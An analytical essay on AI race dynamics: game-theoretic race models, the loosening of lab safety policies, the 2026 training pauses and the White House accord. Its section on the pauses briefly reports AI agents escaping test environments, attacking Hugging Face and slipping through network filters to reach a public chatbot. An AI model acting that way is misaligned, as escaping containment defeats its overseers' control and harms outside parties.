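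xAI offers a limited test of whether a contender needs to keep its alumni once it has them. More than half of the researchers who founded the company with Musk had worked at Google or DeepMind. The Information reported that all of the co-founders except Musk had left, along with more than 50 researchers and engineers since SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. Yet Grok 4.5 came out that July with a score of 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, six points behind the leader. The people who stayed could evidently still build a strong model, perhaps with methods that the founders had taught them. The damage may also take longer to appear, since much of the work on Grok 4.5 probably began before many of its developers left.

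## Whether the spread of know-how intensified the race

Race dynamics are the pressure on developers to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. Ordinary competition also makes companies hurry, but mostly to their customers' benefit. Google was competing in this ordinary sense when it sold Gemini 4 Neon at about half the cost per coding task of its rivals' models. It would have been racing in the harmful sense if it had skipped safety tests to release Neon sooner.

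The companies may gain nothing from racing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that when one company shortens its safety testing to release a model earlier, the others come under pressure to do the same. All of them then invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay much the same.

Frequent releases alone do not show that the race has intensified. That requires evidence that a developer took less care because of a rival. Attributing this to researchers leaving Google also requires evidence that the rival would have been weaker or absent if they had stayed.

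### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

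A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will stay out of a contest to cut safety as long as

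s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the gap stays the same, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, it takes every precaution.

In the model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster by narrowing the expected gap between the top two. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 equal parts on average, so the expected gap is 1/(n + 1). When enmity is 1, expected safety equals this gap. Going from two teams to five therefore lowers expected safety from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the probability of disaster from 67% to 83%.

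These figures come from an example and are not forecasts. The example assumes that teams hate losing as much as they hate a disaster, and that the weakest possible team could catch the strongest by dropping all its precautions. When the top of the capability range is higher, skill matters more than risk-taking, and the danger falls in every version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Information and extra teams

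Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. With e and µ both equal to 1, expected safety is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
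|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Only its own | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Everybody's | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The bottom two rows are equal only because of the values chosen. If enmity stays at 1 and skill matters more, teams are safer when they know only their own capability than when they know everybody's. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the order can reverse. Teams are safest in every case when they know nobody's capability, including their own.

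Adding a team usually raises the risk of disaster, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut safety, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With enmity at 0.5 and µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 5, the paper's formula gives a 3.0% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. With µ at 1, the chance rises from 56% to 72% over the same increase in teams.

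Today's AI industry does not fit the exception well. Developers can compare their released models on public indexes within days, so each knows much more than just its own capability.

### Later models

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that it hurts only the unsafe developer that caused it, which gives a company a stronger reason to be careful. In the 2019 model, developers advance toward a goal in repeated steps, and the safe ones spend more and move more slowly. Its assumption about disasters fits an embarrassing chatbot, which is mostly its developer's problem, better than an AI that escapes everyone's control.

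*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race. An unsafe move gave the player a larger immediate reward and took them further, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Players became less safe when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, Google was more likely to take safety risks in the summer of 2026, when it trailed by months, than the previous November, when it briefly led. But companies may behave differently because, unlike the players, they have safety teams, reputations and regulators to consider.

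The most detailed of the newer models is by an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each lab choose how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

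Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts later rewards. κ is how strongly arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. For three labs, Gan's values give 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the industry would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25%, because no lab could lose its place by waiting.

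| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Months to reach superhuman AI research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The months run from the point at which AI can automate machine learning engineering. Gan fitted the model to the 75% and the 18 months, which come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. The table is therefore useful for showing how the risk changes with the number of labs, but not as evidence of how dangerous the race is. Even the change in risk depends on Gan's initial assumption that the industry's total hazard stays constant as labs are added. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, each lab does not necessarily race harder as the number grows, but the total risk still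 rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who discuss sharing information about how strong each team is, while Gan discusses sharing the methods themselves. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

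A researcher's resignation is a poor substitute for that kind of openness, because only the rival that hires the researcher gets the method, and the others have to work it out themselves. Google's embargo on important papers moves the industry further from Gan's ideal.

### What departures changed in these terms

Departures could make a race more dangerous by adding teams, narrowing the gap between the top two, or giving teams more information about each other's strength.

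The record supports the first of these for the early departures. OpenAI's first research director and Anthropic's chief executive both came from Google, and both companies have led the field. So far, the record does not support it for the later departures. Most of the developers that have come near the frontier since the end of 2024 have no strong link with Google, and the startups of 2026 have not released a frontier model.

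The evidence on whether departures narrowed the gaps between developers is mixed. In the model, a move from the leading team to the second can reduce safety in two ways, by lowering the leader's capability and by raising the second team's. If the leader falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the second team rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and with an enmity of 1 the leader's safety falls by the same amount. But Google was not in the lead in June 2026. Anthropic was first on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI second, so Shazeer's move to OpenAI would narrow the gap at the top and Jumper's move to Anthropic would widen it. Leads have become shorter since GPT-4's, but developers without Google alumni also closed in on the leaders, using published methods, distillation and more compute.

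The case that departing researchers intensified the race is weakest when it rests on information about rivals' models. Researchers who move know how well their old employer's unreleased models work, which a new employer would want to know. But the indexes already show how strong the released models are, and nobody has documented a lab taking less care because of what a recruit said about Google.

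### Google's and OpenAI's emergency responses

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest early case of a developer hurrying because of a rival. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two research groups in April.

Some evidence suggests that Google also became less careful. That April, Bloomberg reported, based on interviews with current and former employees, that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI was still a top priority. Less than two years earlier, the company had been so cautious with LaMDA that Shazeer quit over it. Since Google's competition had changed much more than its technology, race dynamics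 explain its reduced caution better than a new view of the risks does.

The departures only partly explain why the race intensified. OpenAI might never have become a serious rival without Sutskever, but it would probably have released a chatbot like ChatGPT even without its later hires from Google, and that release would have alarmed Google just as much.

Three years later the roles were reversed. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on November 18, 2025, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to press reports, he told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took first place. Nobody can train a frontier model from scratch that quickly, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before November 18.

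Altman's memo shows that OpenAI was under pressure to move faster but reveals little about how much care the company took, since delaying advertisements to improve a chatbot is ordinary competition. The episode also complicates the argument that departures intensified the race, because the pressure came from Google, which had rehired Shazeer the year before, and rehiring people can intensify a race as much as losing them.

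### Shorter tests and revised safety policies

Safety testing provides better evidence of reduced care. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testers blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient. That could also be true, since a computer can run in a day tests that once took a team weeks, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

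Anthropic was under similar pressure that winter. According to an article reposted on Readwise, the company was rushing to keep up with competitors in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. The article calls this a bad time to slow down, though Amodei had in effect promised to do so if the technology became too dangerous.

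Companies have also rewritten their safety policies with rivals in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

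Anthropic made a larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

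The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledges that the situation it warns of "has not yet arisen."

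An appendix closely resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the size of the leader's lead determines how much safety it can maintain. Anthropic promises that if it has, or will soon have, a model capable enough to automate its own research, and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

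Anthropic gave up a commitment to stop and cited competition as the reason, so this is the best-documented case of race dynamics changing a safety policy. Supporters of the change can point out that the company still says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and that it now publishes regular risk reports with some outside review. It also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if they all develop strong safety measures.

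Not every loosening of safety commitments is a response to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six. It explained, plausibly, that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model training, which Anthropic had said a single company could not be expected to do. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed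 on hold.

OpenAI said the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the monitored activity. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

The improvements did not prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported a second pause in late September. On September 20, an agent working on an information-retrieval task had used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and decided not to restart the run in which the escape had happened. It has since required a review before a model moves from research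 to internal use, and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI accepted delays while Anthropic and Google were preparing new models. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half as long as a leading model typically stays in first place.

But OpenAI paused only after its own systems had failed, under public scrutiny, and for weeks rather than months. Its competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon the day before the second pause ended. Both companies had trained those models earlier, so the releases do not show whether they slowed their training. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused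 nonessential training after its own models escaped from external test environments.

Industry leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that the frontier companies had all adopted the word "pacing" by August, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in a motor race, except that nobody had formally agreed to slow down.

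On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had prompted this with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that capabilities had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could catch up.

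Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share and investors' money was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. A leader gains the most from a rule that freezes everyone's position, so the proposal could be both sincere and good for Anthropic.

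### The White House accord

On September 29, two days before OpenAI's second pause ended, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

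The accord's audits could still weaken race dynamics, because a company is more willing to spend money on safety if it knows that its rivals must do so too, and auditors make that easier to check. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so competitors may not learn much from them.

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the accord does not limit speed. Gan's estimate for stronger safety work is more informative. If every lab raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would race faster. Adding a common speed limit would cut the chance to about 4%.

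Restraint by one lab achieves less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. OpenAI has made a similar argument for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and warned that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

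### The case for breaking up Google's control

OpenAI's founders thought a race was better than letting Google win unopposed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Hassabis might create. They also worried that Musk's own plans for OpenAI would give him too much power. A lawsuit later made these emails public.

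Neither of the models above includes this danger. *Racing to the Precipice* treats a single developer with total safety and no rivals as the best possible case, even if that developer ends up with more power than any government. Anyone who fears this outcome has good reason to want several strong developers, and the early departures helped create them.

The same fear makes a race more dangerous, however, because it is a form of enmity. Using the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), we can calculate when starting a rival lab is worthwhile within the model. With two teams, a newcomer expects

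½S + ½(1 − e)S

where S is expected safety. Suppose that Google alone would take every precaution, that the newcomer's capability is as good as Google's on average, and that µ is 1. With an enmity of 0.5, S is 0.58, so starting the lab is worth 0.44 and leaving the field to Google is worth 0.50. With an enmity of 1, the values are 0.17 and 0. The newcomer should enter only if its enmity is above about 0.7, or in other words if it thinks a success by Google would be worth less than about 30% as much as its own.

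A founder who was not certain that Google would be careful could justify entering the race with less enmity. A windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits, would make entering harder to justify, because everyone else would lose less if a rival succeeded.

Dispersal also produced labs with safety as a stated aim. Amodei says Anthropic tried to start a "race to the top," in which companies compete to be safe. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better and no harder to put in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Google alone would probably not have produced the same rules so soon, since it would have had no rival's policy to respond to.

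Having more employers to choose from also makes it easier for staff to object. A researcher who disagrees with Google about a military contract or a withheld paper can now take the same skills elsewhere. If Google were the only company at the frontier, that person would have to leave the field or keep quiet.

### Whether one dominant Google would have been more careful

There are good reasons to think that AI development would have been slower if the know-how had stayed at Google. Google kept LaMDA off the market until ChatGPT forced it to change course. In Gan's formula, a single lab has no rivals to beat and bears all the relevant hazard, so it slows down as much as several labs would under a common rule.

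The history shows only that Google was cautious about releasing products, since it went on training larger language models such as PaLM in the meantime. It was protecting its reputation and a profitable search business, and it might have taken more risks with an AI that no customer would see. Gan's calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the labs, so even a monopoly that followed it would take more risks than society should want.

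A dominant Google would also have faced fewer outside checks. DeepMind has reportedly held back research that made its own models look weak. When several labs compete, others can test a lab's models and publish the flaws. If one company owned all the best models, outsiders would have nothing equally good to compare them with.

Google might have lost its dominance even if its researchers had stayed, since Meta and several Chinese companies built strong models without relying on its former staff. Fewer departures might have meant a few years of less competitive pressure. Those years could have been valuable if Google and governments had used them for safety research, but neither showed much urgency about it when Google had little competition.

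### Investment and rivalry with China

Much of the pressure on developers comes from something other than the spread of Google's know-how. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that, with $7 trillion at stake, industry insiders doubted whether anyone could reconcile safety with the race between labs, companies and countries. A company that borrows heavily for data centers needs revenue to pay for them, and it loses money every month that a finished model sits unused.

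The effects of investment and departures are hard to separate, because well-known researchers attract money. But much of that money would probably have gone into AI anyway after ChatGPT's success, and Google's record spending creates pressure to release products regardless of departures.

National rivalry adds to this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment work, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, and encourage secrecy. When industry leaders asked for a slower pace in September, Donald Trump warned that tighter rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

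Departures from Google explain little of the AI rivalry between the United States and China. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, now could too. DeepSeek had hired mostly from Chinese universities. Even if every researcher had stayed at Google, an American government worried about China would have had a reason to oppose a slowdown, and Google could have cited Chinese competition as a reason against one.

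The pressures also strengthen each other. A lab that wants to pause has to consider its investors, its American rivals and the Chinese companies a few months behind, and removing only one of these pressures might not change its decision. Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after its leaders had asked for one. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation.
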